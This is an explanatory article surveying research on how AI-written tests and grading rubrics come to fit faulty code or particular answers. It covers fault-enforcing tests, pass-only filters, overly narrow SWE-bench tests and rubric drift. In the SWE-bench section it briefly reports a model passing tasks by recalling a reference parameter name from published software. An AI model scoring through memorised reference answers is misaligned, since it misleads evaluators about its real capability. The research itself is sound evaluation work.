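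They also compared code that a model had written with code from elsewhere. Tests were more accurate when the model had seen correct code rather than incorrect code, by 17.1 points for outside code and 8.5 points for the model's own. This seems to contradict the idea that models are especially biased toward their own code, though the results varied widely between models, and in several cases tests were more accurate after incorrect code. Another reading is that a model's own faulty program often reflects a misunderstanding that would have affected its tests anyway, so seeing the program changes them less.

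In the first study by Konstantinou and colleagues, also from 2024, four models judged whether assertions from tests for 24 Java projects were correct. The prompts paired the same assertions with either the original code or a copy with a planted fault. When the prompt included the whole class, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions if the code was right and 47% if it was faulty. For DeepSeek V3, the rates were 55% and 39%.

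GPT-5-mini, a newer model that the researchers tested in the same way, was much better at the task, but its accuracy fell more when the code was faulty. It accepted 92% of correct assertions when shown correct code and 65% when shown faulty code. The drop was largest when it saw the whole class, which was also when it did best on correct code. In a separate trial, warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs made little difference. The models in this study also wrote their own assertions, but only for correct code, so the direct evidence that faulty code worsens newly written tests comes from Huang and colleagues and the 2026 experiment.

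### When the model trusts the familiar program instead

The tests a model writes don't always match the code it has read. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, took Java and Python programs from a large public dataset and kept those that passed every test in a model's first test suite. They then made a mechanical change to a single line, such as swapping a plus for a minus or ending a loop one step early. In a new session, they gave the model the changed program without a description and had it write tests.

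One program counted the distinct strings in a list, and the change made it skip the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected the answer 10, but the changed program printed 9. Across eight models, the average pass rate fell from 100% on the original programs to 66.5% on the changed ones. Of the 23,977 tests that failed on the changed programs, 23,737 passed on the original ones.

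Haroon and colleagues count these tests as errors because they wanted tests that match the current code, as a tool that documents a program should produce. Someone who regarded the changed line as a bug would count them as successes, since they fail on the faulty program and pass on the correct one, as tests meant to check a program should.

The 99% figure is less striking than it looks because the researchers kept only programs whose tests had all passed at first, which selected cases where the model already understood the original. The pass rate also dropped to 79% after edits that didn't change the program's behavior, such as adding an empty branch or renaming a variable, so the altered behavior may not explain the whole fall to 66.5%.

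Haroon and colleagues suggest that the models remembered similar programs from training. The models could also have inferred a program's purpose from its names and structure. Names do carry such information, since when Konstantinou and colleagues replaced test and variable names with meaningless ones, the models they tested became up to 15 points less accurate at judging correct assertions.

The two kinds of fault may explain why seeing the code biased the tests toward its behavior in one experiment and not in the other. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis used faults that models had written themselves, so the code presumably looked reasonable to a model. A mechanical change to a familiar algorithm makes the code look odd, so the model relies on what such a program usually does. If so, seeing the code biases the tests most when the wrong behavior is plausible. For example, many shops offer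 free shipping on orders over 50, so only this shop's own rule shows that its program is wrong. Neither experiment varied how plausible the faults were, so this explanation remains a guess.

### Requirements that the code leaves out

Reading the code also affects which inputs a tester tries. Testing tools often direct a model toward lines that no test has run yet, which cannot help when the fault is a missing line. In an example from *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026), a function must average the whole numbers from $n$ to $m$, round the result and convert it to binary, but return −1 if $n$ is greater than $m$. A faulty version leaves out the −1 case. Two ordinary tests run every line of this version, so a tool that counts lines reports that testing is complete. A test with $n=7$ and $m=5$ would expose the fault but run no new line.

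They propose to count requirements instead. A researcher can artificially raise the weight that a language model gives to one sentence of its prompt, and can measure how surprised the model is by a given text, meaning how low a probability it assigns to it. A test $T$ covers a requirement $R_i$ if emphasizing $R_i$ makes the model less surprised by the test:

$$H(T\mid \text{all requirements, } R_i \text{ emphasized})-H(T\mid \text{all requirements})<\tau$$

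Here $H$ is the surprise and $\tau$ is a threshold at or slightly below zero. Any requirement that no test covers is a gap for the next test to fill.

Tambon and colleagues compared the two kinds of guidance on programs with faults that the existing tests had missed. They gave GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, either the faulty program with its unexecuted lines marked or the task description with its uncovered requirements marked.

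| | Faults triggered | Faults detected | Detected, as a share of triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, guided by code | 61.4% | 18.2% | 30% |
| HumanEval+, guided by requirements | 92.0% | 48.9% | 53% |
| LiveCodeBench, guided by code | 51.5% | 23.5% | 46% |
| LiveCodeBench, guided by requirements | 76.5% | 57.4% | 75% |

LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming-contest problems. Tests guided by requirements had better inputs than tests guided by code, since they triggered more faults. Their expected results were apparently better too, since they detected a larger share of the faults they triggered. But only the model guided by code had read the faulty program, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of seeing the code. A cleaner experiment would mark the uncovered requirements for both groups and show the code to only one.

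The code-guided tests caught four faults on HumanEval+ and five on LiveCodeBench that the other tests missed. Four is few compared with the 31 faults on HumanEval+ that only the requirement-guided tests caught, but the result fits the earlier observation that reading a program can suggest inputs that a description does not.

### Models and software not yet tested

The main comparison of blind and exposed tests used small or inexpensive models, so it is unclear how the most capable models of late 2026 would do. GPT-5 was almost unaffected by a wrong draft in competition mathematics, which suggests that stronger models might also resist a faulty program. On code, however, GPT-5-mini lost as much as models that don't reason before answering, and Huang and colleagues found no strong correlation between how well a model writes code and how easily incorrect code misleads it. The study of altered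 programs included stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but didn't give them a description to compare with the code.

Large software projects are harder to study. Huang and colleagues tried 993 real bugs from public Python projects, but for most of them the models produced no correct test from either the faulty or the repaired code. On the remaining 41, test suites written from the repaired code detected 13.5% of the bugs, compared with 7.1% for those written from the faulty code. The bugs came without descriptions, so the comparison has no blind condition. Charoosaei and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly test single functions at one point in time. They know of none that follows a wrong test through a project's history, where it could fail a correct repair months later.

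The 2026 faults were real mistakes by models, but they occurred in self-contained exercises, and the researchers selected them for difficulty. Ma and Eisty used bugs from Defects4J, a database of faults that developers made and later fixed in working Java software, and kept the code hidden throughout. Repeating their experiment with the faulty code beside each requirement would show how much seeing the code weakens tests for such bugs.

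## When only the tests that the answer passes are kept

Keeping only the tests that a program passes can leave a team with tests fitted to that program, even if whoever wrote them never saw it. Many test generators do this by discarding or rewriting the tests that fail.

In the shop example, this filter removes the correct test for an order of exactly 50. It also removes incorrect tests, such as one that expects free shipping on an order of 20, because the tool can't distinguish errors in the program from errors in the test.

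*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, a tool that adds tests to those Meta's engineers have already written. It drops any new test that doesn't build, fails on any of five runs, or doesn't increase coverage (the amount of code the tests run). In a trial on parts of Instagram, 75% of the tests built, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. The tool drops failing tests because it has no oracle to determine whether a failing test has found a fault or expects the wrong result, and Alshahwan and colleagues consider a wrong expected result more likely.

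When a generated test fails, the test is probably more often wrong than the program. Suppose a model writes one test for each of 100 programs, 10 of them faulty. If a quarter of the tests have wrong expected results, roughly what Huang and colleagues found for blind tests, about 25 fail for that reason. If correct tests expose 3 of the 10 faulty programs, only 3 of the roughly 28 failures point to a real fault. A developer would find most of these failures a waste of time. But those 3 tests are the only ones that found a fault, and the filter discards them with the rest.

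The filter still removes many tests when newer models write them. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), about half of the generated tests failed on average, probably mostly because their expected results were wrong.

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, examined the tests that two of these generators discard. They used 287 faulty student programs from an introductory Python course and correct solutions to the same exercises. One tool, CoverAgent, discards failing tests and tells the model not to write similar ones. The other, CoverUp, shows the model the failure and asks it to try again. CoverAgent rejected 470 tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct solution, and CoverUp rejected 400.

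Of the test suites that CoverAgent kept, 60% failed on the correct solution, as did 68% of CoverUp's. The figure for GitHub Copilot, which writes tests without running them, was only 4%. This comparison overstates how many fault-enforcing tests the filters add, because it counts only suites that pass in full on the faulty program, and few of Copilot's did. Of the 27 that did, 12 (44%) failed on the correct solution. The filters make a larger difference by removing tests that expose the fault. Copilot's suite failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one for 194 of the 287 programs, while the other two tools are designed in a way that prevents them from delivering such a suite.

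Mathews and Nagappan also tried the tools on a real fault in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. For more than three years, its Morse code table left out the dot that begins the digit 1. Both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

### Four classes of generated test

Charoosaei and colleagues studied generated tests using the history of three Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. They took 145 merged pull requests and planted small faults, such as an altered comparison or return value, in and around the functions each one changed. This produced 60,780 faulty versions, or mutants. They dropped every mutant that the project's own tests caught, assuming that developers would not have merged it. Because some of the rest might behave the same as the original, they kept a mutant only if a language model could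 write a test that distinguished it from the original within eight attempts. About 17,500 mutants remained.

For each of these, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code after it, and the differences between them. It had up to six rounds to produce a test that ran the changed lines and passed. It never saw the correct version. An ordinary tool would discard a test that still failed after the last round, but the researchers kept such tests to classify them. They then ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code.

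| Class | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In the shop example, the correct test for an order of 50 is fault-revealing. A test that expects free shipping on an order of 80 is weak because both versions pass it. A test that expects free shipping on an order of 20 is invalid.

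Fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by between 3.5 and 6.5 to 1, but the acceptance rule causes part of this imbalance. A test that passes on the faulty code can only be fault-enforcing or weak, however good the model is. An ordinary tool would therefore have discarded every fault-revealing test in the table. The rounds of revision add to the imbalance, because a test that revealed the fault in the first round may have enforced it by the third. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest repeating the work with generators that don't require tests to pass, which would show how much of the imbalance comes from the rule and how much from the model's reading of the code.

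Of the tests that passed on the faulty code, which an ordinary tool would have added to the project, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforced the fault. Of those that still failed, between 11% and 14% detected it. A developer who investigated the failures would have found a real fault about once in nine tests. The rate would be lower in ordinary work, where most changes contain no such fault.

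For the same reason, the shares in the table apply only to changes that contain a fault the existing tests miss, not to a typical project's test suite. If one change in ten contained such a fault, fault-enforcing tests would make up perhaps 1% or 2% of the generated tests.

Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected the program to raise an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error, and the model wrote a test requiring that error. Without the tests that expected an error, there were still between 2.6 and 4.3 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones.

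### What happens to the tests later

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how long fault-enforcing tests last. They took 2,480 faults, each paired with a test that enforced it, then reintroduced the fault after each later pull request and reran the test. After up to 49 later pull requests, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect the fault.

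The projects' own tests gave limited protection. Developers' tests later detected the fault for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but for only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. These figures are low partly because the researchers had kept only faults that the existing tests missed at the start.

The long survival is also less alarming because the real projects never contained these faults. No user could report one, and no developer could come across one while working on nearby code. The experiment shows that ordinary code changes rarely make a fault-enforcing test harmless, but not how long a team would take to notice the fault by other means.

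In a further simulation, Charoosaei and colleagues let faults accumulate. They began with one fault and its test, then added another randomly chosen pair at each later pull request, if one was available. Some versions of the code contained more than 20 faults at once. At the end of the histories, generated tests still enforced between 83% and 92% of the faults. The projects' own tests detected between 14% and 30% of the faults individually. Counting tests that failed only when all the faults were present together would raise those figures to between 34% and 57% at most. The researchers call this a deliberately adverse stress test, since real projects don't acquire faults so steadily.

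Coding agents may make fault-enforcing tests more likely to accumulate, because they tend to add tests and leave the old ones alone. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Within the same project and for changes of similar size, the odds of adding tests were about 1.5 times as high when an agent had taken part, and the odds of deleting them were between 0.51 and 0.77 times as high. The paper also cites a benchmark in which three agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the right behavior. A fault-enforcing test also passes on the faulty code, so it doesn't warn an agent that anything is wrong.

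The study is also limited because its faults were mechanical changes, some of them unrealistic, and it used a single small model. Charoosaei and colleagues expect stronger models to have the same problem, perhaps more severely, because they are better at following an instruction to make the test pass.

### Hardening tests and catching tests

The filter makes sense for regression testing when the current behavior is known to be right. For example, a programmer who tidies up the corrected shipping program needs tests that will fail if the charge for any order changes. Programmers also write such tests, which they call characterization tests, to record what old code does before they change it when nobody fully understands it.

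Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, distinguish *hardening* tests, which pass on the present version and would rightly fail on some faulty later version, from *catching* tests, which fail on the present version and may thereby reveal a fault in it. They describe the field as stuck in a "Regression Only Trap", because a generator that accepts only passing tests can't produce a catching test.

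A hardening test is *strong* if it should pass today. The test that expects 5 on an order of 50 is a hardening test of the faulty shipping program, since it would catch a later mistake that raised the charge to 500, but it isn't strong because it should fail today. A catching test is strong if it should fail. This test will wrongly fail on the repaired program, so it isn't a strong catching test either. Harman and colleagues consider tests that are weak in both respects the most misleading.

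They propose that an engineer confirm each expected result before the test enters the project, which they say may take only seconds. They think a team might safely skip this step for disposable tests, such as those generated to check a single code cleanup and then deleted. The review helps only if the engineer knows what the program should do. Someone who compares the 5 in the test with the "more than 50" in the program will find that they agree. Charoosaei and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to compare expected results with the specification or the description of the change.

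Meta has since put catching tests into use. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for tests that pass on the code before a change and fail on the code after it. In its more successful version, a language model works out the purpose of the change from the code, title and summary, and lists mistakes a programmer could make in implementing it. The system adds each mistake to the old code, generates tests that detect it, and runs those tests on the real change. It found at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes it examined, compared with 1.6% to 3.6% for tests from Meta's existing hardening tools.

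A failure of this kind shows only that the behavior has changed. Becker and colleagues contacted 41 engineers and asked whether the change was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The other 33 messages (about 80%) led to no confirmed bug, although engineers said they needed only a few minutes to dismiss an intended change. The system ran only on changes that another tool had rated as risky, so the same effort would probably find fewer serious bugs on other changes.

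This method takes expected results from the old program instead of the new one, which helps when the old program was right. Suppose the shop used to charge 5 on every order, and the faulty program is its first attempt at free shipping. On an order of 80, the charge correctly drops from 5 to 0, so a test based on the old version raises a false alarm. On an order of 50, both versions charge 5, so comparing them can't reveal the fault. Finding it requires the shop's rule, under which the charge should have changed.

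### Tests fitted to a correct answer

A check can also fit a correct answer too closely and reject other correct answers. Suppose one programmer repairs the shipping program by moving the rule into a new function called `ships_free`, and writes a test that calls this function. Another programmer changes "more than 50" to "50 or more". Both repairs work, but the second fails the first programmer's test because it has no function of that name. In the terms of the oracle problem, this test isn't complete, since it rejects correct behavior.

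The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an AI system gets a software project and a bug report and has to fix the bug. The fix is checked with tests from the pull request in which human developers solved the problem. These tests must fail on the original code and pass on the developers' fix, so they are selected using a known answer. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and published the 500 that remained as SWE-bench Verified.

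Flawed tests remained even after this screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they enforced implementation details that the task didn't require. In another 18.8%, they were too wide because they checked for functions that weren't in the task description.

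One narrow test came from a task for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The bug report asked for diagrams that show the types declared in a program. The developers' solution happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, so a working solution without that function fails before any test runs.

The 35.5% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with, and unfair tests can cause such trouble. It corresponds to 49 tasks, so the share for all 500 is at least about 10% if the engineers judged those tasks correctly. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated the share across all 500. They had two language models read each description and its tests, without the developers' fix, and decide whether every reasonable solution would pass. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks. Among tasks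 that earlier evidence had sorted, they flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without.

Aggarwal and Hu withheld the developers' fix so that it wouldn't anchor the models' judgment. In a separate trial on 138 tasks, showing the models the fix changed 5 verdicts, while repeating the original procedure without it changed 6. Seeing a correct answer had no measurable effect on this judgment, perhaps because the instructions asked the models to imagine different solutions.

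They then had a model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed the original tests, and 61% now passed. Some of these fixes were still wrong, since looser tests also let through more wrong answers. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed, and most of the passing fixes they inspected had left part of the problem unsolved. Even so, the gap between 61% and 29% suggests that the original tests had rejected many working solutions.

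Narrow tests favor a system that has already seen the reference answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the published software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too, after an audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* led it to estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. It attributed part of the problem to developers writing the tests to confirm one specific change.

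The same fault can distort training, where a model earns a reward for passing tests. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) gives an example in which a program's help text left out one of the program's options. A trial fix made the help text display the option correctly but earned no reward. The fix printed the text, while the test required a function to return it, as in the developers' version.

Making tests stricter can add to the problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) presents a method that uses the developers' fix to find code that SWE-bench's tests neglect, then generates more tests for it. The method is meant to avoid requirements peculiar to that fix. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an inspection of all 500 tasks still found such requirements in the new tests for 53 tasks, and the researchers revised or removed those tests. The final suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that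 had passed before, so the original tests were probably too lenient as well as too narrow. Running each new test on several independent correct fixes would help separate the two errors, but SWE-bench supplies only one fix per task.

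## Grading rubrics written after reading the answer

A rubric can fit an answer as closely as a test can fit a program, but the fit is harder to notice because an open-ended answer has no single correct value to compare it with. In a simple scheme, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

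Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose someone asks how to get limescale and mold off a shower. The answer recommends vinegar for the limescale and bleach for the mold, says how long to leave each on, and suggests opening a window. It doesn't warn against mixing the two, which releases chlorine gas. A rubric written from the question alone might give 2 points for removing the limescale, 2 for removing the mold, 1 for saying how long to leave each product on, and 3 for warning against mixing cleaning products. The answer would earn 5 of the 8 points.

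A rubric writer who has read the answer can raise its score in several ways without meaning to, much as an employer who has met the applicants can adjust the job requirements to suit a favorite.

| Change to the rubric | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 5/8 = 63% |
| Include two more criteria that the answer happens to meet (numbered steps, a friendly tone), at 2 points each | 9/12 = 75% |
| Cut the weight of the warning from 3 to 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
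| Lower the threshold from a warning about mixing to any safety advice, which the open window satisfies | 8/8 = 100% |
| Leave the warning out | 5/5 = 100% |

A rubric drafted from this answer could easily end up like the last row. The writer turns each thing the answer does into a criterion and misses the warning because the answer doesn't include it. As with the shop tests that left out an order of 50, checking each criterion against the question won't reveal the gap.

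Rubrics also have faults that don't come from seeing the answer. *C2* (2026) describes a way to train models to write better rubrics. In its error analysis, annotators who didn't know which model had written each rubric found at least one error in 52 of the 80 from the untrained model, such as leaving out an important requirement of the question or adding an irrelevant one. So a missing safety criterion doesn't prove that the rubric's writer had seen the answer.

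### What the rubric's writer can see

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts criteria by whether they are based on the task, outside knowledge or model behavior. The behavioral group includes criteria distilled from past failures and criteria drawn from the differences between two answers being compared. Only the second kind requires the writer to have seen a candidate answer, so a classification based on what the writer has seen has to separate them.

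| The writer sees | Has the writer seen the candidate? | What the rubric may fit |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | No | The writer's own idea of a good answer |
| A reference answer | No | Incidental features of the reference |
| Other models' answers | No | Habits that those models share |
| The two answers being compared | Yes, both | Whatever distinguishes them |
| The answer being scored | Yes | That answer, including its omissions |

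In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 draft rubrics from the question alone. They told it to make each criterion test one thing and contain everything the judge needs to apply it. "Mentions the capital city of Canada" is not good enough, because it doesn't say that the capital is Ottawa. This makes the judge's work easier but passes the oracle problem to the rubric's writer, who has only the question to work from and must already know the right answer.

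A reference answer can supply that knowledge, but the rubric may then require things that only the reference does, as the tests in SWE-bench sometimes do. If the reference for the shower question uses a commercial descaler, the rubric might require one, so that an answer using vinegar loses marks. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) think that describing an ideal answer works reasonably well in fields with strong norms but is harder to extend to questions where the right trade-offs depend on context.

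### A new rubric for every answer

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to read a question and an answer, then write a rubric for scoring that answer. The rubric names about eight dimensions on average and describes what each score from 0 to 5 would mean in this case. A second model scores the answer on each dimension, explains the score, suggests an edit and rewrites the answer. A rubric about an answer's particular faults is useful for improving the answer, which is the method's purpose, but the score is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

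To find out how much the rubrics depended on the answers, Du and colleagues took 180 questions with three to five answers each. They collected the words in the dimension names of each rubric and measured the difference between two rubrics by the Jaccard distance:

$$D=1-\frac{|W_a\cap W_b|}{|W_a\cup W_b|}$$

$W_a$ and $W_b$ are the sets of words from the two rubrics. The distance is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have no word in common. It averaged 0.37 between rubrics for different answers to the same question, and 0.09 between two rubrics that the researchers generated separately, using only the question. This suggests that the answer strongly influenced which dimensions the rubric contained.

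Some of the 0.37 may still be due to chance. Comparing two blind drafts shows how much blind drafting varies, but exposed drafting could vary more, and the experiment included no comparison of two rubrics drafted from the same answer. The measure also excludes the scoring descriptions, where a threshold could change while the dimension's name stayed the same.

Du and colleagues regard this sensitivity as necessary for an evaluation specific to each answer. Whether it is desirable depends on which words change. Reading an answer that leaves out a step helps if the rubric gains a dimension for missing steps. But the distance also increases if the answer leaves out a warning and the rubric loses its safety dimension, so that it no longer checks for the fault.

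Human raters preferred the rubrics written after reading the answer. They compared two rubrics for each of 240 question-and-answer pairs without knowing where either came from, and scored them from 1 to 5.

| Rubric | Relevance | Coverage | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checklist | 3.33 | 4.03 | 9.0 |
| Written from the answer | 3.97 | 4.24 | 8.4 |

Relevance measured how well the rubric fit the question and the answer, so a rubric written from the answer had an advantage by definition. Coverage measured whether the rubric included the important ways the answer could fail. This is closer to what a check needs, and the gain there was only 0.21 points. The baseline used the same nine general dimensions for every question, so a rubric written for the shower question without seeing the answer might also have beaten it. The result therefore doesn't show that reading the answer helped.

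The results for improving answers have a similar limitation. GPT-5 judged that 73% of the rewritten answers were better than the originals and 7% were worse, but it judged each pair on the same rubric dimension that had guided the rewrite. If no dimension mentions mixing chemicals, the shower answer can improve on all of them and still lack the warning.

### Criteria drawn from two answers

Jia and colleagues' system compares two answers instead of scoring one. A language model first lists the differences in meaning between them, then writes weighted criteria that address those differences. For each criterion it gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 to 2, which is positive if the first answer is better. A separate calculation then combines the verdicts:

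$$s=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The first answer wins if $s$ is positive. Suppose answer A warns against mixing bleach and vinegar, while answer B gives no warning but is slightly better organized and slightly more detailed. The verdicts are 2 for the warning, −1 for organization and −1 for detail. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, $s$ is 0.8 and A wins. With weights of 1, 2 and 2, $s$ is −0.4 and B wins. A model that already favors B could therefore make it win through the weights alone, even if all the verdicts are accurate.

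To limit this freedom, Jia and colleagues give the model a *meta-rubric*, which is a set of instructions for how to write criteria, which ones to prioritize and which failures to treat as non-negotiable. They tune its general part on about 2,000 pairs of answers that people have compared, and keep it fixed during grading. The model that writes criteria for a new pair isn't given people's preference, though it may still favor one answer. The meta-rubric is a kind of partial specification because it settles some priorities before the model processes the candidates.

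If neither answer contains the warning, the difference between them doesn't prompt the model to write a criterion requiring one. This doesn't affect which answer wins, because a criterion that both fail gets a verdict of 0, which shrinks $s$ but can't change its sign. The winner may still be dangerous, so this kind of comparison can't replace a check that an answer is good enough to use. Catching a missing warning would need a fixed check on single answers, like the unit tests and format rules the system includes.

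The system outperformed trained reward models, which score answers without an explicit rubric, on four benchmarks that measure agreement with preferred answers. Because the two approaches differ in many other ways, that result doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the pair. Writing criteria to separate answers may also make rubrics too demanding. In *C2*, training rubric writers to separate answers better raised the share of rubrics without errors from 35% to 52.5%, but it also raised the share that demanded more than the question asked for from 12.5% to 18.8%.

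### What people learn by grading

People often realize what they want from an answer only after reading one that lacks it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals who build products with language models use a tool for writing and testing criteria. They checked a model that picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*.

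Participants found problems in some outputs that they hadn't considered. The model was instructed not to extract hashtags, but one participant noticed that it sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and had to decide whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Another, who had started writing criteria before grading anything, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

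A serious objection to blind rubrics is that they can check only for what their writers foresee, and language models fail in ways that people don't foresee. The rubric misses any unforeseen fault, however carefully its writer has read the question. The shower question mentions neither bleach nor vinegar, so a writer might not think of chlorine until both appear in the same answer. That writer would produce a better rubric after reading the answer. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers also revise their grading rubrics as they find common errors.

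But the participants also relaxed criteria they already had. Two of them first required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing many outputs fail, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns. They may have realized that the original rule was too strict for their purposes, or they may have got used to what the model could do. It's impossible to tell which from the study, because it recorded how criteria changed and not whether the new ones caught more errors. Five of the nine participants both wanted new criteria and reinterpreted old ones, so the same person can learn from the outputs and become more lenient because of them.

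Shankar and colleagues suspect that grading criteria would keep changing as long as new outputs arrive, because people adapt them to what the model does. They compare this with courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases come in. If they are right, a team can't finish its rubric by looking at enough examples, so it has to decide when to stop changing the rubric for the answers it is about to grade.

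Later work on evaluation tools accepts that people find criteria by looking at outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a tool built on this idea, but argues that discovering criteria isn't enough for scoring. People also have to compare answers to find out which criteria separate high scores from low ones, and the resulting rules must account for every input, including those that weren't used to come up with them.

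### When a model does the looking

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested whether language models learn from outputs as people do. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each participant wrote criteria for three requests in their field, such as advice on losing weight, then read three AI-written answers to each request and revised or added criteria. Five language models did the same.

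The people often added criteria because an answer was wrong or had left something out. When one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, she added "Should not include paleo diet; should not include carb cycling." The models mostly described what the answers already did and didn't add criteria for missing or faulty content. In one mathematics task, a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first hint so the student could try the next step, but a model added a criterion that rewarded breaking down the later steps.

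The counts for diet safety show the same contrast. On average, dietitians wrote 1.2 safety criteria before reading the answers and added or revised 2.0 afterwards. The models also wrote 1.2 beforehand but added or revised only 0.2 afterwards. The 0.2 counts only additions and revisions, so it doesn't mean that the models dropped their earlier criteria.

Reading answers also influenced the criteria experts wrote. After reading an answer that opened by saying whether a cereal was a good choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should do so right away. The criterion may be a good one, but it came from the answer. Szymanski and colleagues found that the criteria of experts, ordinary users and models became more alike after everyone had read the same outputs. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any answers and, if there is time, return later to look for errors, but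 that language models write criteria only beforehand.

Whether it helps to read the answer before writing criteria therefore depends on what the reader already knows. A dietitian who knows that a diet is risky can recognize it as a fault in an answer, but a reader without that knowledge may take the answer as a guide to what it should contain. The models in this study date from 2024 and had only minimal instructions, so newer models told to look for omissions might do much better. Szymanski and colleagues also didn't test whether anyone's criteria led to more accurate scores.

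### Learning from some answers and grading others

The writer of a rubric can study other real answers without seeing the one to be graded. Those answers can reveal faults the writer had not foreseen, and the writer cannot directly copy omissions from the candidate answer. If the candidate's author works independently of the other answers, the rubric and the candidate have zero mutual information given the question, as they do when the rubric is written from the question alone.

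*Chasing the Tail* tests this approach. Zhang and colleagues start with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the question, then collect and score answers from strong models. They have GPT-4.1 identify what distinguishes the two highest-scoring answers and use it to revise the rubric. They can repeat this several times. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to say that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer had said.

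They use strong answers because of how reinforcement learning works. Training makes a model more likely to give answers that score highly, and much more likely to give those that score highest. If scores and true quality are both spread evenly from 0 to 1 before training, and $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers that score $u$, the average quality after training is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

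where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. With $\beta=0.1$, an answer that scores 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as one that scores 0. Mistakes at the top of the scale therefore do the most damage, and a rubric that gives full marks to the shower answer makes exactly that kind of mistake.

Zhang and colleagues used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model whose answers had not been used to write them. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. They also tested the trained model on HealthBench and PRBench, two benchmarks with expert-written rubrics for health and professional questions.

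| Rubric for training | Health: win rate | HealthBench score | Finance: win rate | PRBench finance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Revised with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Revised with one pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
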